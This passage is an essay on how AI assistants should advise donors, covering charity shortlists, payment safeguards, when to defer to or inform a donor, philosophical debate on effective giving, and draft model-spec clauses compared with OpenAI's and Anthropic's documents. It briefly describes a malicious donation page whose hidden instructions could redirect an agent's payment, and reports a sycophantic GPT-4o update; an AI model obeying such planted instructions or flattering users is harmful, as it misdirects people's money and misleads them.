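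Legislators wanted those notices because good charities had lost their standing over late forms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2026) cites World Central Kitchen, which feeds people after disasters. The charity lost its standing in April 2024 because of filing delays, and it missed millions of dollars in donations, though nobody had accused it of misusing money. An assistant that finds a charity on the state's list of delinquent organisations should therefore report the problem without implying fraud.

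The US Constitution also limits what states can demand. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court held that asking for charitable donations is protected speech. States can act against fraud, but their rules have to be narrow. A law requiring assistants to recommend particular charities would be much harder to defend than one requiring them to disclose fees.

### From criterion to shortlist

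The assistant should begin by telling the user how it chose the charities, so that she can reject the criterion if she doesn't share it. ideas42 (2020) found that people were more likely to donate when they could see how a list's compilers had chosen the charities. However, a vague suggestion that experts had made the selection raised giving as much as naming the experts did. Donors will evidently trust a list that gives little support for its choices, so an assistant can't treat their trust as evidence that its criterion is sound.

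Three to five charities are usually enough, and ideas42 recommends that range. Eight options worked better on Bagirata, but donors there saw short cards rather than paragraphs in a chat. For each charity, the assistant should give one sentence on what it does, a figure if a reliable one exists, and any important reservation.

Figures may also help donors decide. In *Impact Matters for Giving at Checkout*, Athey, Cerosimo and colleagues tested short messages to PayPal users who could add a small donation when paying. Stating a charity's result as a number increased donations more than a narrative did, but adding an outside endorsement to the number could reduce donations. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business that even a very short message can reassure people about smaller charities. These were impulse gifts, so the results may not apply to someone carefully deciding where to give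 $500.

For our user, the assistant could write:

"I looked for programmes that prevent young children's deaths at the lowest cost, using GiveWell's estimates. Malaria Consortium gives children preventive medicine during the malaria season, for about $7 a child. Helen Keller Intl provides vitamin A supplements for about $2 a child. New Incentives pays families to have their babies vaccinated, which costs about $146 for each additional baby vaccinated. GiveWell estimates that all three save a life for $3,500 to $4,500, which is too close to rank them. If you'd rather support a children's hospital near you, I can look for one, but I probably won't have comparable figures."

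The assistant should disclose any payment connected with a recommendation, such as an advertising or referral fee, next to the charity's name and before the user chooses. The assistant has no access to its developer's contracts, so the developer or operator has to tell it about these payments. If neither has, the assistant can say that it doesn't know of any payment, but it shouldn't promise that there was none.

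### From shortlist to payment

Suppose the user chooses Helen Keller Intl. The assistant should first confirm it has the right organisation, because charities often have similar names. CLA's *California Regulation of Online Charitable Fundraising Platforms* lists the official search tools, including the tax authority's register of exempt organisations and the state Attorney General's registry. California's platforms will no longer have to consider federal tax status when they check a charity's standing, but a donor who wants a deduction should still check it. The assistant can then take the donation link from the charity's own website.

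Assistants can already do most of the remaining work. In August 2025, Matt Hodges asked ChatGPT's agent to give $50 to the American politician Sherrod Brown. The agent found the campaign's website, selected $50 and continued to the payment form, where it returned control to him (Hodges, 2025, *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT*). He paid with a temporary card number that expired after one charge.

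Hodges could check the form himself, but he worried about what would happen if a future agent didn't stop to let him. It might pick the wrong form, set up a recurring gift or enter $500 instead of $50. A malicious page could also contain hidden instructions that redirected the money to another candidate. The temporary card would have prevented repeat charges, but not a payment to the wrong recipient.

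Some tools reduce these risks by keeping the assistant away from the payment. With Fundraise Up, the assistant can provide a link that opens the charity's checkout with the amount, frequency and donor's chosen purpose already filled in. The donor enters her card details there, so the assistant never receives them. But people often accept prefilled values, so they could easily miss an error in the link. If the assistant mistakenly set a one-time $500 gift to monthly, the donor would give $6,000 over a year.

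The purpose of the gift needs checking too. GiveWell's estimate covers Helen Keller Intl's vitamin A programme, but the charity does other work, so a donation without a stated purpose might pay for something GiveWell hasn't assessed. Even a stated purpose may not bind the charity, and Nonprofit Law Blog notes that California often requires platforms to warn donors about this.

Just before payment, the assistant should put the details in one short message: "This is a one-time gift of $500 to Helen Keller Intl for its vitamin A programme, through the charity's own website. I haven't added a tip. Shall I open the payment page?" If anything on that page differs from the message, the assistant should stop and ask the user again.

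## When to follow the donor's choice and when to add a consideration

An assistant that can take a user from a question to a payment page in one conversation has to decide what to mention that she didn't ask about. It should speak up if she has left the choice open, or if it knows something that affects whether her gift will do what she wants. It has much less reason to speak up if she chose a recipient for reasons that evidence about results wouldn't change. Many donors have such reasons, and they are often good ones.

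### What donors want from a gift

*A literature review of empirical studies of philanthropy* (Bekkers and Wiepking, 2011) draws on more than 500 studies to identify eight main influences on giving: awareness of need, being asked, costs and benefits, altruism, reputation, psychological benefits, values, and efficacy (the donor's sense that her gift will make a difference). A cost-effectiveness estimate is directly relevant to efficacy and perhaps to altruism, but hardly at all to the rest.

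Most research on giving explains why people give rather than how they choose a charity. For *How donors choose charities*, Breeze (2013) interviewed 60 committed British donors by telephone. All of them held accounts with the Charities Aid Foundation, which lets people set money aside for giving. Almost all agreed that charity should help people in need, but many of their own donations had little to do with need. One man who said charity was for people who were hard up, at home or abroad, had put a large sum towards a Victorian steam engine and hoped to blow its whistle one day.

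Breeze calls this giving by taste, though some of her interviewees described something closer to a debt. Their reasons included gratitude, loyalty, faith and attachment to a place, which an estimate of deaths averted per dollar doesn't measure. A man who had had a quadruple heart bypass supported the British Heart Foundation. Another had killed butterflies for his collection as a boy and now gave to butterfly conservation to make up for it. A woman gave to mountain rescue because a team had helped bring her father down from a mountain when he died. Others supported a local hospice, or a parish in Zimbabwe with links to their church.

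A larger survey had similar results. Chapman (2022), in *Psychology of Giving*, presents 1,849 explanations that donors around the world gave for their charity preferences, all of which referred to someone's identity. Of these, 991 mentioned who the beneficiaries were, but only 108 (about 6%) mentioned how needy they were.

Both studies rely on what donors say about themselves, and Breeze's interviewees were richer and older than the British public. According to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Behind a Donor's Choice*, the interviewees also cared about results, and picked charities they thought were well run or would have the biggest impact. A donor who chose a cause out of grief can easily want her money to do as much as possible for it.

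### Preferences that would survive the facts

A donor's stated preference is what she asks for, and her informed preference is what she would want after learning the relevant facts. The two are often the same, and her reason for the choice is the best clue to whether they are.

| Reason a donor gave Breeze | Information that might change the choice |
|---|---|
| A heart charity, after his own bypass | Evidence that another heart charity does more |
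| A church's partner parish abroad | Evidence that the money isn't arriving |
| Local charities, because donors can see that they are efficient | Evidence of how well they actually perform |
| Charities with patrons she admires, because she has no time to read accounts | An evaluator's findings |
| An old list, kept partly out of laziness | A reminder that he could revise it |

The man who had a heart bypass might switch to a better heart charity, but probably not to a charity that provides malaria nets. The woman who looks at patrons is using them as a shortcut for judging quality, so better evidence of quality would help her do that.

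However, an assistant can only guess what a donor would choose if she were better informed. If it acted on that guess, it could send her money almost anywhere and claim that she would have agreed. It should use the guess only to decide whether a fact is worth mentioning, and then let her decide what to do about it. A donor who changes her mind after hearing a fact has not necessarily corrected a mistake. In the experiments by Small and colleagues, doing a few arithmetic problems halved people's gifts to Rokia, even though the problems told them nothing about her.

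### The case for deferring

The simplest argument for following the donor's choice is that the money is hers. University of Kent's *How Donors Choose Charities* (2010) distinguishes giving from paying tax by the freedom to support what one cares about. Governments often take a similar view. MPSA's *The problem with discretionary philanthropy* cites a British policy paper that advocated giving to causes one cares about, and American tax deductions that leave the choice of charity largely to the donor.

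Many philosophers also think that the duty to be charitable usually lets people decide when, how much and to whom they give, unlike the duty to repay a loan, which requires paying a fixed sum to a particular lender. The philosopher Richard Miller argues that a donor may even pass over more urgent causes for one that her life history has made especially important to her.

Donors also make commitments. Someone who has promised to sponsor a colleague's run would break her word by sending the money to a better charity, and a hospice may have hired a nurse because it was counting on its monthly donors. It isn't always clear what counts as a commitment. One of Breeze's interviewees had lost enthusiasm for some of his charities but felt obliged to keep giving to them. If he asked an assistant to repeat last year's gifts, the assistant could reasonably ask whether he wanted any changes, without proposing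 any.

Finally, redirecting a gift takes it away from whoever would have received it. If our user moves her $500 from the girl's page to malaria nets, the girl's family gets $500 less. More people may benefit overall, but an assistant that mentions only that gain leaves out the family's loss.

### The case for informing

A choice is less fully the donor's own if she made it without facts that would have mattered to her. A patient who agrees to an operation hasn't really chosen it if her doctor kept quiet about a safer one. Many donors seem to lack an important fact, since people in Caviola's experiments underestimated how much charities differ.

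The analogy with medicine is limited because a patient's decision mostly affects the patient, while a donor's affects strangers. The girl's family can make its case on the fundraising page, but the children who would sleep under donated nets have no way to reach the user. Their interests give an assistant a reason to mention an option the user may not know about, though they don't entitle it to override the user's choice.

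Some donors also put little thought into their choices, which gives an assistant less reason to defer to them. Donors told Breeze that they gave to whatever caught their eye, or stuck a pin in a pile of appeals. One man tended to respond if a letter arrived on his birthday. Breeze concludes that the distribution of donations partly reflects how much fundraising charities do, especially by post, rather than how much need there is. An assistant that always follows the user's first inclination will therefore often favor whichever charity's fundraising reached her first.

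This argument applies best when the donor's preference is weak. A man who gives because a letter came on his birthday would probably lose little by hearing about an alternative, while a woman giving in memory of her father has already thought about what the gift is for.

### Whether giving less effectively can be wrong

Some philosophers think donors make a moral mistake when they choose a less effective charity. If they are right, an adviser might have more reason to speak up.

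Peter Singer opened the modern debate in 1972 with the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter very little compared with a child's life. Singer concluded that we ought to prevent bad things when we can do so without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance" (quoted in Sinclair, *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*). This principle requires people to give a great deal, but it doesn't require them to give wherever each dollar does the most good, and Singer didn't claim at the time that they must.

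Most people find the principle too demanding and regard many gifts as optional. *Whether and Where to Give* (Pummer 2016) argues that this doesn't make the choice of charity optional, though people often infer that it does. Suppose one runaway train is heading for one stranger and another for a hundred. You can stop either train, but only by losing an arm. Because that is such a large sacrifice, you may refuse to stop either. But if you are going to lose the arm anyway, it seems wrong to save the one person rather than the hundred, because saving the hundred requires no greater sacrifice. In the same way, it could be wrong to give $1,000 to a weak charity instead of a much better one, even if it would have been permissible to keep the money.

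The argument depends on the better option requiring no greater sacrifice from the donor, and Pummer counts any loss to her projects, relationships or personal concerns as a sacrifice. If she cares deeply about fighting blindness, giving to another cause is a greater sacrifice, which may make the less effective gift permissible. His principle therefore applies most clearly to charities she cares about equally, such as two that both fight blindness. He thinks it also applies when the better option requires a slightly greater sacrifice. If someone could save one person by losing an arm, or a hundred by losing the arm and getting a mild sore throat, it would still seem wrong to save only the one. On this view, a faint preference for one cause does not justify doing far less good.

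Pummer adds that a donor can usually split her money. Her attachment to a less effective charity might justify giving it part of the money, but not all of it.

McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, supports effective altruism but doubts that the comparison with rescues works. He begins with Shelly Kagan's example of someone who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. This is clearly wrong, because she has already taken the risk and could just as easily save the child. McMahan then puts the child and the bird at different entrances, so the rescuer must choose between them before she takes any risk. If the danger is great enough that she is allowed to stay outside, he can't explain why it would be wrong to go in for the bird. Donors are in this second situation, because they choose a charity before they give any money.

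On this reasoning, donors would have a stronger duty to choose well once they have given up the money. Someone with a donor-advised fund gave hers up when she paid it into the fund, so she resembles the rescuer who is already inside the building. An assistant would therefore have a better reason to raise effectiveness with her than with our user, whose $500 is still in her bank account.

Joe Horton's article "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017) identifies a difficulty for anyone who accepts Pummer's conclusion. In his example, you can save either one or both of two children from a collapsing building, but either way it will crush your arms. It seems permissible to save neither and wrong to save just one. But then a person who refuses to save both apparently ought to save neither, which is absurd. Horton answers that anyone willing to lose her arms for one child can't use that loss as an excuse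 for leaving the other, so she ought to save both. If she still won't, she ought to save one.

Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, objects that Horton's answer makes the duty depend on willingness, so that a person who was willing to make the sacrifice but didn't would have acted wrongly, while a miser who never considered it would not. Pummer suggests that someone who isn't going to do the best thing is still permitted to do the next best. Muñoz, in *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, reaches a similar view by separating the reasons for an act from a person's prerogative to avoid the sacrifice it requires. That prerogative lets you keep your arms, but it doesn't justify wasting the sacrifice once you make it. A wasteful gift can therefore be wrong without being worse than no gift. None of these philosophers accepts that a donor who won't choose the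 best charity ought to give nothing, so an assistant shouldn't make a modestly useful gift sound worse than keeping the money.

It is unclear how many real donations the argument covers. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, thinks that it covers few, and that effective altruists therefore need to argue that well-off people have fairly demanding duties to give. Berg (2024), in *Why Ten Percent?*, points out that the movement has been strict about where people give and much looser about how much, with 10% of earnings as the usual benchmark. An assistant could easily copy this imbalance by questioning our user's choice of charity but never asking why she was giving $500 and not $5,000. It would then be treating Singer's demand about how much to give as too intrusive to mention, and his closely related demand about where to give as ordinary advice.

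Sinclair offers a reason to take the user's response to the girl seriously. He argues that leaving the child in the pond is so clearly wrong because the passer-by has engaged with her plight, and walking on would deny her basic recognition. The same can hold at a distance. If a man dials a wrong number and the stranger who answers collapses during the call, the caller ought to get help, even from another state. The user has read about one girl's illness and is deciding what to do about it, so on Sinclair's view the user's concern may be more than a reaction to a vivid photograph. In later work, Pummer argues against giving such engagement much weight, using cases where a stranger's distance or a live video of his terror makes no difference to whether you should save him. Philosophers still disagree about this, so an assistant shouldn't present either view as settled.

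Even if Pummer is right about what donors should do, an adviser who believes a donor is making a moral mistake may still be wrong to raise it unasked. His argument most strongly supports raising a comparison when the user has no particular attachment to either of two charities and one does much more good. Donors also seem to find comparisons most useful then.

### When one adviser talks to millions

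A popular assistant gives similar advice to everyone, so any value it favours spreads much further and meets less opposition than the views of an opinionated friend, who may influence a dozen people whose other friends will disagree with her. This could also remove useful variety in what donors support. One of Breeze's interviewees, for example, supported arthritis research because she thought cancer attracted more sympathy. If every donor used the same adviser, fewer people would notice what it had missed.

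Anthropic's ties to effective altruism make this worse, because a user may reasonably wonder whether advice that favours the movement's charities serves her or the company's friends. The answers probably come more from training text than from company policy, but that only partly answers the concern, since a developer can choose to leave a convenient bias alone. If a company whose founders belonged to a particular church made an assistant that suggested the church's favourite charities to people who had asked about something else, most users would want to know about the connection, even if the charities were excellent.

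These are good reasons for an assistant to be modest and open about its criteria, but weaker reasons for it to stay silent, because silence also has large-scale effects. Suppose 100,000 users each plan to give $500 to a family's fundraiser, and one added sentence would lead them to move 2% of the total to malaria nets. At about $5,500 per life saved, that $1 million would prevent roughly 180 deaths. The families would lose the same $1 million, about what 500 medical campaigns raise at the median. A developer that leaves the sentence out accepts those deaths to spare the families that loss.

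The figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows how many users would change their minds. Adding the sentence also differs morally from omitting it in some respects, since a user can fairly hold an assistant more responsible for pushing her than for failing to raise something. But when a user asks an open question, the assistant can't leave its own judgment out, because it has to choose which charities to name.

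### Forethought's argument for good citizenship

*AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, by the research group Forethought, argues that AI should sometimes act to benefit people other than the user, even if this makes it slightly less helpful to her. Its human examples include a lorry driver who stops at a crash, and a financial adviser who mentions that a client could leave money to charity in her will and explains the tax consequences.

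Forethought accepts that this could let AI companies impose their own values, so it proposes that companies be transparent about any such behaviour and keep it uncontroversial. It suggests imagining asking all users how they would want AI models to behave in everyone's conversations, not just their own. Users might then want models to encourage actions that benefit everyone. But they would not agree on whether models should try to expand or restrict access to abortion, so models shouldn't do either unprompted.

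Cost-effectiveness passes this test in some forms and fails it in others.

| What an assistant might volunteer | Who would probably object |
|---|---|
| "Your employer may match this gift." | Hardly anyone |
| "Charities with the same aim can differ a lot in their results." | Few people, though researchers disagree about how well anyone can measure the difference |
| "Malaria nets would do more good than this girl's treatment." | People who give more weight to personal ties or justice, or who doubt the estimate |
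| "You should give wherever your money does the most good." | Many donors, and philosophers who defend latitude |

In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) agree that cost-effectiveness should guide donations but dispute how it is measured. They say that evaluators usually assume the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one did. That assumption works for bed nets but fails when a programme achieves almost nothing until it reaches a threshold, as when two farmers can move a boulder that neither could move alone. Footbinding in China had lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation once enough families gave it up. An evaluator judging an anti-footbinding campaign by its early results might have told donors to stop just before it succeeded. Côté and Steuwer conclude that the best available methods can't separate good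 charities from the rest as sharply as effective altruists would like.

Redirecting a gift also leaves the original recipient worse off. The user's employer could match her donation without harming anyone she cares about, but moving her money from the girl to the nets would leave the girl's family with less. Forethought's financial adviser avoids this problem by raising the possibility of a bequest without recommending a recipient.

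When an assistant is deciding whether to volunteer a consideration, it is more useful to ask how many people would object, and how strongly, than whether anyone would. By that measure, it has good reason to volunteer comparisons between charities with the same aim, but little reason to volunteer a ranking of causes. A reader of Forethought's article replied that no social aim is uncontroversial, because every ethical constraint has opponents. If assistants could therefore pursue no social aims, they could not mention the matching gift, let alone rank the charities.

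Forethought's idea of transparency also needs to apply within the conversation, because a published policy doesn't help a donor who has never read it. If an assistant brings up bed nets because its developer wants it to mention effective charities, it should tell the donor that it is adding a consideration of its own.

### When amplifying is defensible

Suppose the girl's mother asks an assistant to make her fundraising page more moving. The assistant can help. It usually avoids strengthening an appeal because the user is still deciding, but the mother has already decided. Her readers will know that a parent is asking them for money, and they can ask another adviser about the appeal.

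The same reasoning applies to a volunteer writing to colleagues before a sponsored run, or a charity asking for help with its winter letter. The assistant should use only details the user has supplied and believes to be true. It shouldn't invent a deadline or make the child's prognosis sound worse. It can also suggest including facts careful donors will want, such as whether the money goes to the hospital.

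Appeals compete with each other. If assistants make families' pages more moving, donors may not give more in total, and families who don't use an assistant could lose out. Refusing to help this mother wouldn't solve that, since other families would still have help. But the risk to families without an assistant is a good reason for developers to make the same help easy to get for people with little money or poor English.

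An assistant on a charity's own website may also speak for that charity, if visitors can see this is its job. It shouldn't present itself as an independent adviser. Our user asked a general assistant whether she should give, so she can reasonably expect a fair answer.

### Rules for each kind of request

How much an assistant should add depends on how open the decision is, what is at stake, and whether the user would welcome the point. To judge whether she would welcome it, the assistant can ask itself whether she would be annoyed to learn later that it had kept quiet. Most people would be annoyed about a hidden fee, but someone who gave $20 to a colleague's sponsored run wouldn't mind that nobody had told her about malaria nets. A planned bequest of $50,000 deserves more questions than a small gift like that or a fee, because a mistake would be expensive and the donor couldn't correct it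 after her death.

| Request | How open it is | What is at stake | What the user would probably welcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open question | Very | Where all the money goes | Options, with reasons | Inform |
| A cause already chosen | Partly | Differences between charities in that cause | Comparisons within the cause | Inform within the cause |
| A named charity to check | Partly | Whether the charity is honest and does much good | A direct answer, and perhaps alternatives | Answer, then offer a comparison |
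| An appeal that has moved her | Unclear until she says | The child's treatment, and other people the money could help | Depends on her aim | Ask, then defer or inform |
| A religious obligation | Narrowly | Whether the gift fulfils the duty | Facts that fit the rules | Defer to the rules and inform where they leave room |
| An instruction to pay | Hardly at all | Errors, fees and fraud | Warnings about the payment | Defer, but report problems |
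| Help with raising money | Hardly at all | Other people's trust | Better wording and corrections | Amplify truthfully |

Each rule has a serious objection. When a user asks an open question, critics can say that an assistant that informs them changes their goal from "do some good" to "do the most measurable good" without telling them. The assistant can reduce this problem by stating its criterion and offering to use another, but many users will accept the first one they see.

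Giving donors information about options within their cause assumes that everyone agrees on what the cause includes. Pummer repeats a commonly cited comparison in which $40,000 trains one guide dog in the United States or pays for surgery that helps 2,000 people blinded by trachoma, an eye infection. Both options help blind people, but one of Breeze's interviewees supported charities for the blind partly because his wife was blind and had a guide dog. If he asked about guide dogs and an assistant answered about trachoma, it would be widening his cause without asking him. The assistant should start with the cause as the user described it and ask before broadening it.

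When a user names a charity, they can mistake the assistant's judgment of its honesty for a judgment of its results. The assistant can prevent this with a one-sentence offer to compare the charity with others, although a user who is giving in memory of a relative may find even the offer tactless. If the user has mentioned the relative, the assistant should leave the offer out.

A religious donor might object that the assistant has no authority to decide which choices her tradition leaves to her, and scholars of the same faith often disagree. The assistant should therefore say whose interpretation it is using and, if the answer affects whether she has fulfilled her duty, suggest that she ask someone she trusts.

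The rule for instructions could come to have the most serious drawback. As more people pay through assistants, more gifts will arrive as instructions, and an assistant that never comments on them may rarely inform anyone. But the payment step is a bad time to reopen the choice. McMahan doubts that effective altruists could permissibly arrange giving so that donors commit their money first and only then discover a duty to send it elsewhere. An assistant could instead offer to review the user's giving for the year at some other time. She could then compare charities without feeling that the assistant was holding up a gift she had already decided to make.

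The moving appeal is the hardest case. If the user says that she wants to help this girl, then under the rule the assistant should help her do it and not bring up malaria nets. Someone who cares about the other children can fairly object that her answer was uninformed, because she gave it before learning how much $500 could do for them. Asking whether she wants to help this girl or sick children more widely reduces this problem a little, because she learns that there is another option and can ask about it. A developer could reasonably go further and allow one neutral sentence about what the same sum would do elsewhere, provided that the assistant also said what the girl's family would lose and then dropped the subject. The better choice depends on how many users would be glad to have heard that sentence, which nobody has measured. Either way, if she asks the next day whether her $500 could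 have done more elsewhere, the assistant should tell her about the nets.

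## Writing the advice into a model specification

A developer that wants its assistant to follow rules like these has to write them into its model specification or show that the specification already implies them. Neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's constitution has a section on charitable giving. Their general rules forbid an assistant from pushing donors towards a charity for reasons of its own, and they leave the final choice to the donor. But they don't settle whether the assistant should tell the user with $500 about malaria nets. A short clause on charity would settle more of these cases, though it is hard to write one that suits every kind of donor.

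### OpenAI's Model Spec

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI had already asked its models to avoid pushing an agenda and to be objective by default. The new version keeps objectivity as one of its stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. So if our user writes "help me make the case for this page", she should get a one-sided case. If she instead pastes the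 page and adds that it made her cry, she should still get a balanced answer that doesn't amplify her reaction.

The previous year's version, OpenAI (2025), compares the model to a conscientious employee who doesn't agree to everything. The model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but it must respect the user's final decision. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, even though the Spec prohibited this. On the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it adjusted GPT-6 in ChatGPT to use less flattering language. According to the announcement, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applies to users on the Free and Go plans but not to the main GPT-6 model on Plus and Pro. Two donors on different plans might therefore get more or less enthusiastic responses to the same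 fundraising page.

The new Spec also deals with points the user has missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's instruction that the model consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences. For example, the model can tell a user about to send an angry email that she might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she will eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made". An assistant that expects our user to prefer malaria nets after some thought may mention them, but it can't drop the girl's page from her options based on that guess. OpenAI tells the model to raise such points "when appropriate", so the model still has to judge when that is.

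OpenAI's mission is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Under the 2025 Model Spec, models should keep this mission in mind when they interpret the Spec, but should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to. A model therefore may not treat the mission as a reason to send donations wherever they save the most lives. A section called "No other objectives" also bars models from adopting further goals, such as earning revenue for OpenAI or enforcing morality. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same distinction between the company's goal and the model's. An assistant can give cost-effectiveness figures to help a donor who wants to do good, but not to pursue a goal of its own to save as many lives as possible.

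When a user's aims are unclear, the 2025 version lets the model assume that she weakly favors kindness and the flourishing of humanity. This gives an assistant some reason to include highly effective charities when someone asks where to give. The assumption can't override anything the donor has said. It may also matter less now, because Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had removed or played down some of its language about kindness and loving humanity.

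For assistants that can spend money, the 2025 version requires a clear agreement on what the model may do. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant confirms the dates, the area for the hotel and a $4,000 limit before booking anything. A donor's agreement might cover one gift of $500 to one named charity. If that charity's payment page stopped working, the assistant would have to go back to the donor rather than send the money to a similar charity, even if it was confident that she would approve.

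### What operators can ask for

OpenAI resolves conflicts between instructions through a chain of command, in which each level overrides the ones below it. Mowshowitz found this chain fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The charity examples in this table are invented.

| Level | Who sets it | What it might mean for charity advice |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Never recommend a charity to earn money for OpenAI |
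| System | OpenAI | Take extra care when a teenager wants to donate |
| Developer | The operator | "Discuss only our hospice" |
| User | The donor | "Only consider charities in Ohio" |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a default that context can change | Keep the shortlist brief |

An operator's instructions therefore outrank the donor's. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop called Acme tells its assistant not to bring up other shops. If a customer asks about them, the assistant should steer the conversation back to Acme's products without disparaging anyone. OpenAI treats following this instruction as correct, so a hospice could presumably tell its chatbot not to bring up other charities.

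OpenAI gives operators this freedom partly because it expects overly restrictive products to lose out in an open market. Competition protects donors less well than shoppers. Someone who buys a bad kettle soon finds out, but a donor rarely learns what her gift achieved, so she has little reason to go elsewhere next time. OpenAI also commits not to let anyone use its models for manipulation. A hospice's chatbot shouldn't falsely tell a visitor that a patient will go without pain relief tonight unless the visitor donates.

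### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to share relevant information by default, even if the user hasn't requested it. Other considerations can outweigh this, such as an operator's legitimate business reasons or the information not being useful enough. Telling a donor about a hidden platform fee would easily be useful enough, while the usefulness of mentioning malaria nets depends on what the donor is trying to achieve.

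Anthropic also asks Claude to be even-handed, and compares its role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should give balanced information in neutral language and generally keep its opinions to itself. But Anthropic warns against false balance where the evidence is clear. So if a user takes a charity's four-star rating as proof that its programme works, Claude should correct her. If she asks whether saving a child's life abroad matters more than comforting a dying neighbour, Claude should set out the considerations without saying which matters more.

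Anthropic's constitution says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, which clearly includes what a donor does with her own $500. It also rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses, and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the constitution says, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant that quietly put its favourite charity first would fail this test, but one that openly lectured every donor about bed nets would pass.

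Anthropic lets operators restrict Claude to particular tasks, but not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. For example, if a hospice's chatbot is restricted to discussing the hospice and a visitor asks how the hospice compares with other charities, Claude should say that it can't help with that comparison.

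### Forethought's draft text

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft wording that deals more directly with when to speak up. It is based on a couple of days' work on four imagined conversations, and it describes its conclusions as very tentative. None of the conversations is about charity, but the advice carries over fairly easily.

Under the draft, an assistant may raise a consideration the user didn't ask about if it does so openly, with a phrase such as "One thing that I'll flag separately". Forethought would have the assistant do this more readily when more is at stake and when the user seems open to the point. It also suggests that the assistant ask whether someone of integrity would feel obliged to speak up. The assistant should not raise a point that the user would probably find preachy or irrelevant.

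In one example, a US senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise. The senator cares about passing laws and pleasing voters at home. The assistant first identifies the bills that meet those aims. It then mentions that a pandemic preparedness bill meets neither aim especially well but could matter enormously, and returns to the aide's question. In another example, an executive at OpenAI dismisses the company's alignment team and wants help justifying giving it little computing power. The assistant says that it disagrees, gives a reason, and then provides the wording. Forethought makes an exception only for requests that would break the assistant's rules against causing harm.

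The bar is harder to apply to donations because the draft doesn't specify whose stakes count. The $500 is a moderate sum for our user, but it is also about one-eleventh of what it costs to save a child's life with nets. An assistant that counts only the donor's stakes will hardly ever mention the nets, while one that counts everyone's could find a reason to mention them in almost every conversation.

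If the assistant offered cost-effectiveness estimates only to donors who seemed receptive, it would mostly inform people who already knew about them. Donors who already sound like effective altruists are the most likely to welcome an estimate, while someone who mentioned her parish might never hear of one. The assistant would also be guessing what each donor wants to hear, which OpenAI tells its models not to do when they decide whether to be objective.

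### A first attempt at a clause

A developer that wanted its assistant to inform donors might begin with something like this:

> When a user asks about giving to charity, help them do as much good as possible. If another donation would achieve much more, say so openly. Then help with whatever they choose.

The wording sounds reasonable, and like Forethought's draft it ends with helping the user. It works passably for an open question, such as where to give $500, which gets the user a few strong global health charities. But she never learns that they were chosen for measurable good because of the clause, not because she asked for that.

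It does much worse with a man who writes, "My wife died at the hospice in March, and I'd like to give $500 in her memory. How do I do that?" The clause requires the assistant to tell him that his money could pay for about 80 malaria nets. Adding "be tactful" wouldn't fix this, because the assistant shouldn't make the comparison at all when he has only asked how to make a gift in his wife's memory.

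The clause requires a comparison that nobody can make for the girl's page. A model told to compare might invent a figure, or treat the missing figure as a sign that the gift would achieve little. The clause also leaves out the question of whether the user wants to help this girl or sick children in general.

If a Muslim donor asks where to pay $500 of zakat, the assistant could recommend a charity where her donation wouldn't count towards her obligation, because the clause doesn't require the assistant to follow the religious rules.

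The clause has to specify which parts of it an operator may override. Suppose the hospice tells its chatbot to promote only the hospice. If operators can't override the clause, the chatbot will send visitors to other charities, and few charities would want to use the model. But the hospice could present its chatbot as an independent adviser if it were free to override the whole clause.

### Revising it

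A second version gives much more weight to the donor's choice:

> Help donors make the gift they have in mind. If they ask where to give, offer a few options and explain how you chose them. If they have chosen a recipient, do not suggest another unless they ask. An operator may limit you to its own cause.

This clause handles the open question well, and the memorial gift too, unless the hospice has closed. An assistant that took the third sentence literally might then help the widower pay whoever now owns the hospice's name. Models could handle the girl's page differently. Because the user asked whether to give, one model could treat the page as the user's choice and help her pay, while another could treat her question as open and list three charities. The zakat donor gets options, but the clause doesn't limit them to eligible recipients. If a visitor asks the hospice's chatbot whether the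 hospice is the best place for her money, the chatbot could answer yes without breaking the clause.

A third version fills these gaps:

> Help people give in the way they intend. If they have left the choice open, suggest a few options within any limits they have set, including religious ones, and explain how you chose them. If you can't tell whether they want to help one recipient or a wider group, ask once. If they have chosen, don't propose another recipient unless they ask. Always mention fees, signs of fraud, and anything else that could stop the gift from doing what they intend. Name the source of any estimate and never invent one. Don't use guilt, flattery or false urgency. An operator may limit you to its own cause. Even then, make clear who you speak for, answer truthfully, and tell people if you can't compare it with other charities.

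| Case | Reply under the first version | Reply under the third version |
|---|---|---|
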